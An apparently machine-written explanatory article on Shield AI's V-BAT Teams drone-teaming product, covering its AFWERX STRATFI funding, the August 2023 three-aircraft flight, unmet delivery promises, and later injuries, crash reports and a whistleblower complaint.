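# V-BAT Teams: Shield AI's program for flying several drones as one team, and its AFWERX funding

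## The drone, the software and the Air Force contract, 2020 to early 2022

V-BAT Teams is a product of Shield AI, a defense company in San Diego. It lets several of the company's V-BAT reconnaissance drones carry out one mission together while one person directs them. The product is a computer that fits in the drone's payload bay and runs Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. AFWERX, the innovation arm of the US Department of the Air Force, helped pay for its development, and Shield AI launched it in October 2023.

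The main appeal of drone teams is that they could need fewer operators. A military drone usually needs one or two pilots on the ground, so a unit that wants to watch three places at once needs three crews. If the aircraft could split the task among themselves and adjust to one another, one operator could assign the job and monitor the result. The Air Force is still working on this problem. AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026) includes drone formations that follow a leader among its research topics, with reduced operator workload as a stated aim.

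### The V-BAT and Hivemind

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with Ryan Tseng and the autonomy specialist Andrew Reiter. According to Cushman, in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*, they began with quadcopters that helped soldiers clear buildings, the first step in what the company called "climbing the aviation food chain". In 2021 Shield AI moved into larger aircraft by buying Martin UAV, which made the V-BAT. It also bought Heron Systems that year, whose software had beaten a human F-16 pilot in dogfight trials run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, reported that the company was worth $5.6 billion by December 2025.

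The V-BAT takes off from its tail, tips over to fly on a wing, and lands on its tail again, so it needs no runway and is useful on ships. It is toward the light end of Group 3, a Pentagon size class that runs from 55 to 1,320 pounds. The best official guide to its endurance is the U.S. Coast Guard's requirement of at least 12 hours of flight, given in *Coast Guard awards contract to procure cutter-based unmanned aircraft system capability*. That contract, from June 2024, is worth $198.1 million according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Nabs $200 Million Coast Guard Award To Operate V-BATs*, and under it Shield AI owns and flies the aircraft. Operators supporting US Marines were launching V-BATs from the amphibious ship USS Portland in September 2021. The investor research site Sacra also lists Ukraine and the Dutch navy among the users.

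Hivemind is easier to understand by comparison with an ordinary autopilot. Before takeoff, the operator of an ordinary autopilot marks points on a map, each with an altitude and a speed. The autopilot then holds the aircraft on the line from one point to the next, using satellite navigation to check its position. It does this reliably but does nothing else. If an enemy jams GPS, the position estimate drifts. If an air-defense radar turns up on the route, a person has to notice it, draw a new route and send it over a radio link that may also be under attack.

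Software like Hivemind replaces the list with a loop that runs on board. Shield AI (2022) named the main components. State estimation works out where the aircraft is and how it is moving, using whatever sensors still work. Mapping and computer vision build a model of the surroundings. Path planning picks a route toward the objective within limits that people have set, and the loop repeats as new sensor data arrives. The operator supplies a goal, such as searching an area, instead of a route.

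The difference grows with the number of aircraft. Three drones on waypoints need three routes, and somebody has to keep the routes apart and redraw them when one aircraft drops out. In theory, a drone with onboard planning can account for the positions and tasks of the others as it plans. This assumes that the aircraft can exchange some information. Shield AI advertised Hivemind for places where both GPS and radio fail, but it did not explain in its 2022 announcement how a team would coordinate with the links between its members cut.

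The software has since spread beyond the V-BAT. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Shield AI was one of six vendors to win Air Force contracts in 2026 for the mission software of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. It was also one of three with funded production options.

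### The research contract of September 2020

In September 2020, before it owned the V-BAT, Shield AI announced a $7.2 million contract from the Air Force through AFWERX. The award was made under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the federal program that funds research by small firms in phases. The partner was the Strategic Capabilities Office, which is under the Secretary of Defense, and the work was intended to benefit US Army aviation units.

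Shield AI (2020) planned to apply reinforcement learning to teams of fixed-wing drones. In reinforcement learning, engineers let the software try actions, usually in a simulator, score the outcomes, and adjust the software so that high-scoring actions become more likely, instead of writing out the behavior themselves. For a drone team, the score might rise with ground searched or targets found and fall with aircraft lost. Shield AI planned to start with reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition without GPS, then move to more complicated missions. It also expected the method to speed up the whole process of getting from simulation to working aircraft. The company did not name an aircraft or a flight date in the announcement.

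### How STRATFI works

The larger award came through the Strategic Funding Increase, or STRATFI, which the Air Force introduced in March 2020 to address a gap in the SBIR system. A Phase I contract pays for a feasibility study and a Phase II contract for a prototype. Phase III covers what follows, including purchase, but contains no SBIR money, so a military customer has to pay from its own budget. Many firms reach a working prototype and find no such customer ready. Officials call this the "Valley of Death", and Tresslar, in *AFWERX Ventures division launches Notice of Opportunity*, described STRATFI as a bridge across it.

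To qualify, a company must still count as a small business and have a Phase II contract that is at least 90 days old and either active or recently finished. It cannot be carrying out an earlier STRATFI project, and the work must take place in the United States. It also needs a military organization that agrees to be the customer and end user. The company and its government backers prepare a package of plans, funding letters and agreements. If AFWERX selects the package, the customer's own contracting office requests a proposal, negotiates and makes the award.

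AFWERX contributes between $3 million and $15 million of SBIR money over up to four years, and only if the company brings matching funds. AFWERX's *What is the difference between the STRATFI opportunity and the TACFI opportunity?* gives the current matching rule. For each SBIR dollar, the company must bring either two dollars of other government money, or one dollar of other government money and two of private money.

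| Matching route | SBIR | Other government | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government only, smallest award | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Government only, largest award | 15 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Government and private, smallest award | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Government and private, largest award | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Breaking Defense's *Shield AI to work on swarming drones, autonomous rotorcraft for Air Force*, published in February 2022, put the Shield AI contract at "up to $60 million". Shield AI had announced only that it won the maximum amount. The largest award on the mixed route, with the minimum matching funds, comes to exactly $60 million. It is fairly safe to infer that Shield AI received this award, although no official source breaks its figure down this way.

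This reasoning assumes that the matching rule was the same at the time, and it seems to have been. The March slides in AFWERX's *STRATFI/TACFI* (2022) show the same range and ratios, and their list of changes for 2022 includes none to matching. The totals for the first round, in 2020, are also consistent with the rule: $101 million of SBIR money, $102 million of other government money and $342 million of private money.

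On this reading, half of the $60 million would be investors' money rather than a payment by the Air Force. AFWERX's *DAF PY26.1 STRATFI Program Matching Funds Guidance* (2025) excludes a company's own research budget and ordinary loans from the match. It counts outside equity investment, including investment received up to two years before the application, if the money goes toward reducing the product's technical or commercial risk. Shield AI raised $210 million in equity in August 2021, according to Shield AI (2021). If the Air Force accepted that round as the match, the company had raised the private share seven times over before it announced the award. Whether the Air Force did so is not public. Related contracts from other offices can also count toward the government share.

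STRATFI continues in much the same form. In the 2025 round, AFWERX selected 27 STRATFI projects and 88 under TACFI, a smaller sister program, with combined funding of $499 million from SBIR, $556 million in government matching and $768 million in private matching, according to AFWERX's *Strategic & Tactical Funding Increase Program*. SBIR's legal authority then lapsed for six months until a law of April 13, 2026 renewed it through September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). STRATFI is unchanged "for now", according to AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026), but there is also a new kind of award worth up to $30 million.

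### Which contract, and how much money

A Pentagon contract notice reprinted in Defense Daily records a $14,989,097 modification to Shield AI's contract FA8649-20-C-0158. The modification was for drone operations that provide intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for special operations ground forces. The place of work was Hurlburt Field in Florida, home of Air Force Special Operations Command. The Air Force obligated the full amount at the time of award, using fiscal 2021 SBIR funds.

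The notice very probably records the STRATFI award, although the word STRATFI does not appear in it. The sum, $14,989,097, is $10,903 below the $15 million cap, and four times that sum is $59,956,388, which a reporter would round to $60 million. The funding is SBIR money, and the location belongs to the command that Shield AI named as its partner. The form of the award also fits. AFWERX's *Program Year 25.1 STRATFI Notice of Opportunity Ask Me Anything* (2024) lists modification of the earlier Phase II contract as one of two ways to make a STRATFI award.

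If so, it did not extend the $7.2 million contract of 2020. The amounts suggest that it extended a separate and much smaller Phase II contract. According to the notice, the contract's total value after the modification was $16,391,909, which leaves $1,402,812 for the original contract once the new money is subtracted. Had the $7.2 million contract been the base, the total would have been at least $22 million. The two are easy to confuse because the "20" in the contract number marks an award in fiscal 2020, the year of the September announcement. Their subjects also overlap somewhat. Colonel Nathan Diller, then the AFWERX director, said the STRATFI award would help "in this case, Soldiers", and the earlier work also had an Army purpose.

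The public evidence supports about $15 million of SBIR money obligated to the project, meaning the government had legally committed to pay it but had not necessarily done so. The notice does not identify the other $15 million that the government would have owed under the matching rule, and planned funding of this kind can shrink. The fiscal 2021 funds suggest that the project belonged to the 2021 round. AFWERX first reported that round's selections with $275 million of SBIR money and $309 million of government matching across both schemes, but its award history two years later shows $201 million and $177 million, for slightly more projects. There is no evidence that Shield AI's match fell short, but an "up to" figure from early 2022 is poor evidence of what anyone eventually spent.

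### What the award was to buy

The main task was to put Hivemind on several V-BATs and have them work as a team for Air Force Special Operations Command. The command called the idea AI for Small Unit Maneuver and counted it among its five main innovation efforts. A group of drones would scout for small teams on the ground in places where an enemy contests the air and jams signals. Shield AI called Hivemind "combat-proven" in its announcement, presumably because of its use on the quadcopters, since it had yet to be integrated with multiple V-BATs.

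Brandon Tseng told Breaking Defense that Shield AI's engineering approach was like building one professional athlete first, then multiplying it across the team. The company wanted each aircraft to be competent alone. Such a drone can still do something useful if it loses contact with the others, but it must carry enough computing power to plan for itself. That is easier on a V-BAT than on a drone as small as the Perdix, an expendable aircraft from an earlier American swarm project. Tseng expected the first teams, of three to five aircraft, to be ready for operation and production by the end of 2023, with larger teams to follow.

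A second task concerned the ALIA, an electric aircraft from Beta Technologies that takes off vertically and that the Air Force was considering for moving troops and cargo. Shield AI announced that it "will start integration" of Hivemind on the ALIA, in simulation only, to prepare for installing it later on the real aircraft. Breaking Defense, after interviewing Tseng, instead described the ALIA work as a further phase that the Air Force could approve if the V-BAT work succeeded. This second account is more cautious and probably closer to the contract's structure. The contract notice gave the V-BAT work an expected completion date of June 30, 2023, a few weeks before the three-aircraft flight that August.

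## From simulation to a three-aircraft flight and a product, 2022 to 2023

In August 2022, seven months after Shield AI announced the STRATFI award, the company reported that Hivemind was flying a team of three V-BATs in simulation. Shield AI's *Hivemind for Operational, Read-and-React Swarming* (2022) describes the test, in which the virtual aircraft had to monitor a wildfire in a 10 by 10 km region. The region contained three smaller "Named Areas of Interest", a military term for places that a commander wants watched. Engineers ran the scenario several times, varying conditions such as the locations of possible enemy threats or friendly forces.

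The wildfire mission was easier than breaching air defenses or hunting Scud missiles, which Shield AI also advertised the software for, because a fire spreads but does not hide, jam radios or shoot. The company wrote that other missions would "simply require new models and scenario-generated inputs", which seems optimistic for any mission with an opponent who reacts.

### The three parts of Hivemind

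Hivemind then had three parts, and the simulation used all of them. One of them, Hivemind Edge, ran on the aircraft ("edge" means computing on the device instead of on a distant server). It included a layer that adapts the software to a particular airframe and, above that, a loop of sensing and planning. Brandon Tseng later summed up this loop as perception, cognition and action in The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*.

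Hivemind Design let developers build, test and analyze behaviors on local or cloud computers, and assemble them from reusable "blocks." Hivemind Commander was for operators and their trainers, and covered mission planning, command and training. Shield AI intended Commander to support both a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. The company did not specify which actions would need approval.

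### What the team has to work out

Shield AI has not published how its aircraft divide the work, so the following example illustrates the problem, not the company's solution.

With three aircraft and three areas, there are six ways to pair them. The software could estimate the flying time for each pairing and choose the one in which the last aircraft arrives soonest. Each aircraft would then sweep its area in overlapping strips. At an assumed 80 km/h, a V-BAT crosses the whole region in seven and a half minutes. Even if the areas lay at three corners of the square, one aircraft could circle all three in about 26 minutes. A single drone could therefore have checked every area twice an hour, but three can keep all the areas under watch at the same time.

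Shield AI later summarized the job as "Detect, Identify, Locate, and Report". To detect a fire, the software has to find something in the camera image that differs from the background, such as a hot spot in infrared. To identify it, the software has to tell a fire from a sun-heated roof. To locate it, the software converts a point in the image into a position on the ground, using the aircraft's position, the camera angle and the terrain height. An error of one degree in the camera angle puts a fire 3 km away about 50 meters off, and any error in the aircraft's position adds to that. The software then reports the fire to the operator, ideally only once. If two aircraft report fires 80 meters apart, the software must determine whether there are two fires or one fire with two slightly wrong positions.

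Suppose one of the three aircraft runs low on fuel while a second is watching a fire. The third could alternate between its own area and the one left unwatched, or the second could leave the fire for a few minutes to help. The better choice depends on how much the operator cares about the fire compared with the unwatched ground, so a person has to set that priority beforehand or be available to decide. The two remaining aircraft must also adopt the same new plan. If each makes a sensible choice from different information, both may fly to the same area.

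Simulation is a cheap way to try hundreds of such cases, but Shield AI did not report how many it tried, how often the team found the fire, or how long reassignment took. A simulator contains only the faults its developers thought to include, so the next step was to fly.

### The flight of August 2023

The company had planned to conduct several flight tests and deliver three prototype V-BATs with Hivemind by August 2023. On August 30, Shield AI (2023) announced that three real V-BATs had monitored simulated wildfires as a team. It worked with the Sensors Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory, AFWERX's parent organization, on the flight, which was the final STRATFI milestone. The announcement does not mention delivery of the three prototypes.

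Shield AI did not specify what it meant by "simulated wildfires." The team may have put heat sources or other markers on the ground for the cameras to find, or engineers may have fed virtual fires into the software while the aircraft flew over empty land. The second setup would test flying and coordination but not detection with real cameras.

Brian Marchini, the technical director who ran the demonstration, described it in *Shield AI’s New AI Product for Unmanned Aircraft Flight* (Rose, 2023), a company-linked article on the jobs site Built In. He was operating the three aircraft in front of a crowd that could not see the screen over his shoulder and had trouble hearing him. He gave the aircraft a new task, stood up, turned around and began to explain what they were doing. A guest then pointed out that he was briefing the crowd while operating three aircraft. Tseng told The War Zone what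 is almost certainly the same story, with about 20 government customers in the room, and added that the engineer "isn't really flying them".

Aviation Week's *AI Pilot Controls Three V-Bat UAS In AFWERX Demo* said more strongly that the team monitored the fire "with no human intervention". That fits Marchini's account if it means that nobody steered the aircraft, but not if it means that nobody instructed them after takeoff, since he gave them a new task in flight. A person chose the task, and the software worked out the routes and flew them, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. Marchini had his back to the controls for part of the briefing.

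The phrase also doesn't rule out safety pilots. Test teams often keep one ready to take over each aircraft, and a flight could still count as free of intervention if none of them acted. Shield AI has not disclosed whether it had any. Marchini trusted the system enough to turn away because he had worked with it for many weeks of tests before the event, which gave him more experience than an ordinary user would have.

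Even so, the flight was progress over the simulation. Three aircraft ran the software in real wind with real radios as potential buyers watched. They received a new team task in the air and continued without steering while their operator talked.

They could not have learned much about reliability from the flight, and the public can learn less. Shield AI has not published a detection rate, the number of false alarms, a list of faults or the number of times an operator stepped in, and there is no public independent evaluation. The company did not describe any jamming of GPS or radio during the flight. It said the work put it "on a path" to teaming without GPS and communications in the following year, which suggests that there was no jamming, or at least that jamming was not the point.

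The Air Force has filled few of these gaps. In the company's announcement, Colonel Tom Meagher, who led AFWERX's Prime division, discussed the path to fielding and the reuse of autonomy software on larger aircraft, but not how the V-BATs had performed. AFWERX's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) does not mention Shield AI or the flight, though it covers another autonomy test, in July 2023 at Duke Field in Florida, of a "watchdog" that checks an autonomous pilot's commands against safety and operational limits. AFWERX had thousands of contracts to choose from, so the omission is not strong evidence of anything.

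The Air Force could publish more when it ran a test itself. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin* gives the date, place and three-hour length of a July 2023 flight in which AI software controlled an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet much larger than the V-BAT. It also mentions a safety framework with several layers. These are basic facts rather than an evaluation, but the announcement of the V-BAT flight includes none of them.

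The OECD is the only outside body to have classified the event, and it relied on press coverage. *Shield AI Demonstrates Autonomous Drone Swarm for Military Use* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists the event as a "hazard" because AI-controlled military drones could plausibly cause harm later. The entry records no actual harm, and the label is not a measure of how well the software worked.

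### The product of October 2023

Shield AI launched V-BAT Teams on October 9, 2023, less than six weeks after it announced the flight. The product's computer has an Nvidia graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, according to Shield AI (2023). In October 2024, Shield AI's product page, *V-BAT Teams*, listed the model as Nvidia's Orin, rated at 100 trillion operations per second. The company says the computer can be installed within minutes in one of the V-BAT's three payload bays, leaving the other two free for sensors or other equipment.

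Much of that computing power is used for work that would be unnecessary with GPS. One of the listed functions is visual odometry, which estimates the aircraft's distance and direction of travel by tracking features on the ground from one camera image to the next. Small errors build up with distance unless the software can recognize a known landmark and correct its estimate. There is little to track over open sea. This matters because the product's first planned mission was searching large areas of ocean, as engineering director Willy Logan told Magill (2023) in *Revolutionizing Defense*. Shield AI has not published figures for how accurately a V-BAT navigates over water without GPS.

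The company promised software updates every quarter and a new computer every two years. Frequent updates let engineers correct faults quickly and respond to new kinds of jamming, but each test result applies only to the software version tested. A customer who saw the August flight would need new tests, or at least a careful review of the changes, to know that a version delivered a year later performs as well.

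The operator uses a rugged ground control station that Shield AI describes as the size of a briefcase. Marchini told Rose that the interface needed a major overhaul so that it could accept goals such as "search this area for X and let me know when you find it" instead of routes. Getting it right took many rounds of testing with users, and that work was still going on near the launch. In late August, company vice president Brett Darcey told Defense One that 2024 would be a big year for working out how Hivemind fits with operators on the ground, starting with the first release of command software called V-BAT Commander (*Shield AI drones demonstrate autonomous teaming under USAF contract*, 2023).

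Shield AI's statements about takeoff and landing also differ. On its product page, the company promises fully autonomous missions "from take-off to landing". In November 2023, a month after the launch, the Hivemind engineer Cristina Sorice told Rose that the company was still "working towards" a system that would let one operator task a team and would include streamlined launch and recovery. Sorice's account is the safer guide to what existed that autumn.

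### When the links fail

Shield AI's boldest technical claim is that V-BAT Teams works without GPS or communications. "Communications" covers at least two links, the team's link to its operator and the link among the aircraft. Losing the operator link harms teamwork much less than losing the link among the aircraft.

If jamming cuts off only the operator, the aircraft can still share what they see, divide the search and cover for one that drops out. Until contact returns, they cannot report a find to the operator or receive a new goal. Onboard software is well suited to this case, which Logan described to Magill as one where an enemy disrupts GPS and the data link to the human pilot.

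If the aircraft also lose contact with one another, each can follow a plan set earlier. For example, each could stay in its own area and altitude band to avoid collisions, and return to a meeting point at a fixed time. The plan could include a rule such as "if you receive no signal from your neighbor for ten minutes, search the neighbor's area too". But this rule is crude, because a silent neighbor may have crashed or may be working normally while its signals are jammed. The remaining aircraft cannot tell which, so it may abandon useful work to repeat a search already under way. It also cannot receive news of anything its neighbor has found. Without GPS the problem gets worse, because each aircraft's estimate of its position drifts differently and the aircraft can no longer compare these estimates.

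More computing power does not remove this limit, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. Two parties whose messages may get lost can never be certain that both will act on a shared plan. Engineers can make failure less likely with better radios, short bursts of contact or an aircraft that relays messages for the others. Shield AI used a V-BAT as an airborne radio relay in a 2026 flight in Oklahoma with Hornet drones from Destinus Defence, while Hivemind managed the formation, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. The claim of working without communications is therefore credible for a single aircraft finishing its task, and for a team cut off only from its operator. A team whose members cannot communicate with one another can only follow old plans, unless they can observe each other with their sensors, which Shield AI has not shown.

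### Lasers and small munitions

From the start, Shield AI sold V-BAT Teams for targeting as well as for surveillance tasks like the wildfire scenario and ocean searches. At the launch, it promised that teams would "find, fix, and target thousands of enemy assets". Targeting can mean passing coordinates to somebody else's missile, or pointing a laser at the target so a weapon can home in on the reflected light. Janes' *Shield AI leverages V-Bat improvements for US Army's FTUAS programme* (2021) reported that US Special Operations Command was already having such a laser added to the V-BAT.

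The product page goes further in its "Onboard Kinetics" section, which describes one V-BAT marking a target with a laser while a second delivers "the kill shot" with Northrop Grumman's Hatchet. The Hatchet is a guided munition 12 inches long that weighs 6 pounds, and Shield AI says a V-BAT has already released one successfully. The company also says the Hatchet has 80 percent of the explosive power of a 500-pound bomb. That cannot be literally true of a weapon with about 1 percent of the weight, although a small munition that lands precisely may do comparable damage to some targets.

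This seems inconsistent with what Logan told Magill in November 2023. Asked whether the company planned to deploy armed V-BATs, he said no, though he expected armed drones across the industry in future. Both could be true if the munition was an option for later buyers, but anyone reading the page would assume it was part of the offer.

The two-aircraft strike is also where broken links would matter most. One aircraft has to hold the laser spot on the target until the munition arrives, and the other has to release the munition at the right moment. Hatchet navigates by GPS and inertial sensors before it searches for the laser, so jamming could affect the weapon as well as the drones. Logan expected a drone to find and locate a target and a human to then decide whether to engage it. That requires a working radio link, so a team that follows this rule has to hold fire when jamming cuts the link,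 unless the operator approved the strike beforehand. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page explains whether V-BAT Teams would hold fire or rely on prior approval.

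## Promised deliveries and the public record, 2024 to 2026

Shield AI gave dates for its teaming plans three times. In February 2022, Brandon Tseng gave Breaking Defense targets for the next three years. When Shield AI announced the three-aircraft flight in August 2023, it promised to field the capability in 2024. At the product launch that October, it said it planned to start with teams of four and double that number each year, which implies teams of 8 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

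| Date | Promise | Publicly known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Three to five V-BATs, ready for operation and production, by the end of 2023 | Three flew together in August 2023, and the product went on sale that October |
| February 2022 | About 10 V-BATs in 2024 and up to 30 in 2025 | No known flight or delivery |
| August 2023 | Teaming fielded with US forces in 2024 | No known fielding |
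| October 2023 | V-BAT Teams delivered and "on the battlefield" in 2024 | No known delivery or use |
| October 2023 | A team of four, doubling every year | No known flight by more than three |

The August 2023 flight is still the largest publicly known flight by a team of only V-BATs. As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a customer receiving V-BAT Teams or of any armed force using several V-BATs as one team.

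Some use of V-BAT Teams could have gone unannounced. Special operations forces, the intended first customer, publish little. According to Mathews, Shield AI's own staff fly the aircraft as a service under nearly all of its US military contracts. They could therefore fly a team without delivering anything. Still, Shield AI publicizes much smaller achievements, and it would have had a strong commercial reason to announce the first customer for a product it had called "a new type of conventional deterrence".

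The company also described teaming as unfinished after the 2024 deadline had passed. In April 2025 Heath Niemi, its vice-president for growth and business development, told Janes that work to integrate Hivemind was "ongoing" and that "swarming, teaming autonomy" was "coming down the road", as Rosenberg reported in *Navy League 2025* (2025). Niemi was introducing Block 5.3, a new version of the aircraft. The version that Shield AI was about to deliver therefore lacked teaming 18 months after the launch, though a generous reading is that teaming worked on the old version and engineers had yet to move it to the new one.

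Nathan Michael, Shield AI's chief technology officer, told Mathews that the first V-BATs sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind and could not cope with jamming. Engineers then needed about eight months in 2024 to add it. Yet in October 2023 Ryan Tseng, then the chief executive, had announced that teams of V-BATs running Hivemind "can be purchased today" for use under the same kind of jamming. If making a single V-BAT work under jamming took most of a year, the team product was probably much further from use than the launch suggested.

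### Single V-BATs in Ukraine and at sea

Individual V-BATs have a much stronger record. With Hivemind on board, the aircraft passed two trials in Ukraine in summer 2024, according to Ukrainian documents that Mathews reviewed. In the first, testers used seven jammers to try to bring it down over two days. In the second, it flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and spotted a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which Ukrainian forces then hit with a rocket.

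Shield AI eventually sent more than 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, most of them bought by European allies. The company says they flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. In one mission that April, a V-BAT flew about 80 kilometers into Russian-held territory over two days and helped destroy two headquarters and barracks used by drone pilots. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine* reports more than 130 sorties, but that figure includes training flights.

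Neither Mathews nor Inside Unmanned Systems mentions V-BATs dividing a task among themselves. The missions are good evidence that one V-BAT can navigate and find targets under jamming, which a team would also need to do, but they don't show whether several V-BATs can coordinate.

At sea, too, the V-BAT has mainly provided surveillance from ships, as under the 2024 Coast Guard contract. According to Shield AI (2026), the US Navy chose the company in April 2026 to compete with other firms for up to $800 million in similar work. Shield AI (2026) also credits the V-BAT with helping to intercept more than 100,000 pounds of narcotics in the Caribbean.

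Foreign orders continued through 2026. The Greek army ordered V-BATs to watch the Aegean (Pagni, *Greece orders more V-BAT UAVs*, 2026), and Poland signed a contract for V-BATs to fly from a navy vessel (Shield AI, 2026). India's order comes closest to a team purchase. Its army will receive V-BATs, Hivemind licenses, and a kit for developing and testing its own autonomous missions (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026). India might be able to build its own teams with these, but Hivemind also runs on single V-BATs, so the licenses do not show that India bought teaming.

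### Two injuries

In April 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A service member rushed to catch it and grabbed the propeller, which cut off the tips of three fingers. Much of the Navy's investigation remains secret, but Mathews obtained a summary through a records request. Investigators found that Shield AI's preflight briefing did not include enough instructions for emergencies, and that its training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. It took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services because of poor phone signal.

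Shield AI replied that a qualified employee immediately gave medical care and arranged transport to the nearest medical facility. Ryan Tseng called the accident a "Swiss cheese situation", meaning that several small failures had happened to coincide, and denied that the company had deeper safety problems.

The Navy's investigation grounded V-BATs for two weeks, including those already in operational use. Customers put off purchases, and Shield AI blamed the accident for its 2025 revenue of about $300 million, short of its $400 million target. The company added a warning to the duct around the propeller and required hands-on practice. Later it redesigned the aircraft to launch and land without anyone holding it. Rosenberg said the features of Block 5.3 included new landing gear, automatic takeoff and landing, a stronger engine that runs on military fuel, and a payload of up to 40 pounds instead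 of 25.

Automatic landing also removes an obstacle to flying drones as a team. Four drones launched together run low on fuel at about the same time, and a crew would struggle to catch each one by hand. Shield AI advertised autonomy from takeoff to landing for V-BAT Teams in 2023, but automatic landing seems to have arrived only with the 2025 redesign.

The second injury came on May 12, 2026, during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas. A V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third. Her condition worsened after two operations to reattach the fingers, and she was moved to a military hospital in Maryland, according to Jeans's Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, which made the accident public on June 5. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures, not … a product defect", but did not identify the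 violation. Romania's defense ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. DroneXL (2026) objected that the company had named a cause before its customer finished investigating.

A year earlier, Brandon Tseng had told Forbes that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", as quoted in eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. This is a weak defense because any injury can be blamed on a failure to follow procedure, and in 2024 the Navy had found fault with both the procedures and the training.

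### The crash count and the whistleblower

The injuries involved people standing next to the aircraft, but the Reuters investigation also reported crashes. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Jeans that Shield AI keeps about 200 upgraded V-BATs in its own fleet, and that crashes during testing or training destroyed more than 50 of them in 18 months.

Shield AI did not comment on those crashes. It said its customers had had 10 "operational mishaps" since the upgraded aircraft entered service in early 2025, and that such mishaps "are common" for a drone like this. It also cited 18,000 flight hours since 2019. DroneXL noted that the two counts can both be true, because the crashes were in the company's own fleet and the mishaps involved customers' aircraft. Test crews fly unfinished software and push aircraft to their limits, so more crashes are to be expected in the company's fleet,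 but losing a quarter of it in 18 months is still a lot.

If the 18,000 flight hours include the internal fleet's, 50 crashes would be roughly one every 360 hours. The true rate for the 18 months must have been higher, since some of those hours were flown years earlier. A 12-hour flight, about the longest the aircraft can make, would therefore carry at least a 3 percent chance of loss. The calculation does not hold if the company left test flights out of its total, and no published figures show whether it did.

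Jeans reported that a V-BAT crash-landed on a runway in Portugal in September 2025, during a NATO-led demonstration of uncrewed systems. Jeans also reported that Shield AI paused flights for several weeks in February 2026 to find the causes of a series of crashes, one of which had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres.

In July 2025 the company was testing a feature meant to let V-BATs detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew a Cessna near the drone, with one employee's young son on board, and had to turn away when they realized it had not detected them. Jeans reported no specific reply from Shield AI about this flight. V-BATs in a team can avoid one another by sharing their positions over the radio, but a passing light aircraft may not broadcast its position, and each drone added to the team also has to detect it.

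Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, made the most serious allegations in a whistleblower complaint filed with the US Department of Labor in May 2026. Miller alleged that the company falsified or removed data in its internal crash reports to make the V-BAT look better, and used the altered data to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and five countries. He also alleged that during one test the company told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. In a separate lawsuit, Miller claimed that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Reuters found at least three employees who had raised such concerns in the past 18 months and then left or lost their jobs.

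Shield AI declined to discuss ongoing litigation, but said that "these claims lack merit" and that it would defend itself vigorously. The reported allegations remain unproven, and none concerns V-BAT Teams or the August 2023 flight. The Greek allegation is still relevant to teaming, because outsiders know about the three-aircraft flight mostly from Shield AI, and people watching drones fly cannot tell whether software or a person is steering them. Flight logs could settle the question if a court or a customer obtained them.

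The report does not seem to have driven customers away. Romania said its $30 million contract remained in effect, and Poland's order was announced 18 days later. Buyers may have found the company's answers convincing, or they may have made their decisions before the report came out, since military purchases take a long time to negotiate. Greece's order doesn't show how customers reacted, because Shield AI announced it three days before the report.

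### Why reliability matters more for a team

As an invented example, suppose each V-BAT has a 2 percent chance of failing to return from a sortie, independently of the others. The chance that a team of four all come back is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of losing at least one. For the larger teams that Shield AI planned, that chance rises to 15 percent with 8 aircraft, 28 percent with 16 and 48 percent with 32. A single crew might see a 2 percent failure rate as occasional bad luck, but the largest team would lose at least one aircraft on almost half its sorties.

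A V-BAT costs about $1 million, so a team of four would lose an average of $80,000 worth of aircraft per sortie. After each crash, people on the ground may also have to find the wreck, keep it out of enemy hands or put out a fire while the other three aircraft are still flying.

A team, however, can continue its mission after losing an aircraft, while a lone drone cannot. In the example, the chance of losing all four is about one in six million. This is one of the best reasons to use a team, but it depends on the remaining aircraft detecting the loss and taking over the missing one's work, which is hardest when jamming keeps them from communicating. It also depends on the failures being independent, and they often aren't. Every aircraft in a team may run the same software update and fly through the same icing or jamming, so a single problem could bring down several at once.

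If a large team lost aircraft at a rate close to the internal fleet's, reassigning work after a crash would be routine. Shield AI has not published a test of such reassignment with real aircraft.

### From V-BAT teams to mixed teams

No larger team of V-BATs appeared in public, but Shield AI extended Hivemind to other vehicles. According to Shield AI (2026), Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target jets at a range in California in December 2025. A Navy official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the service's aviation command, said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026) describes a test with uncrewed boats in September 2026.

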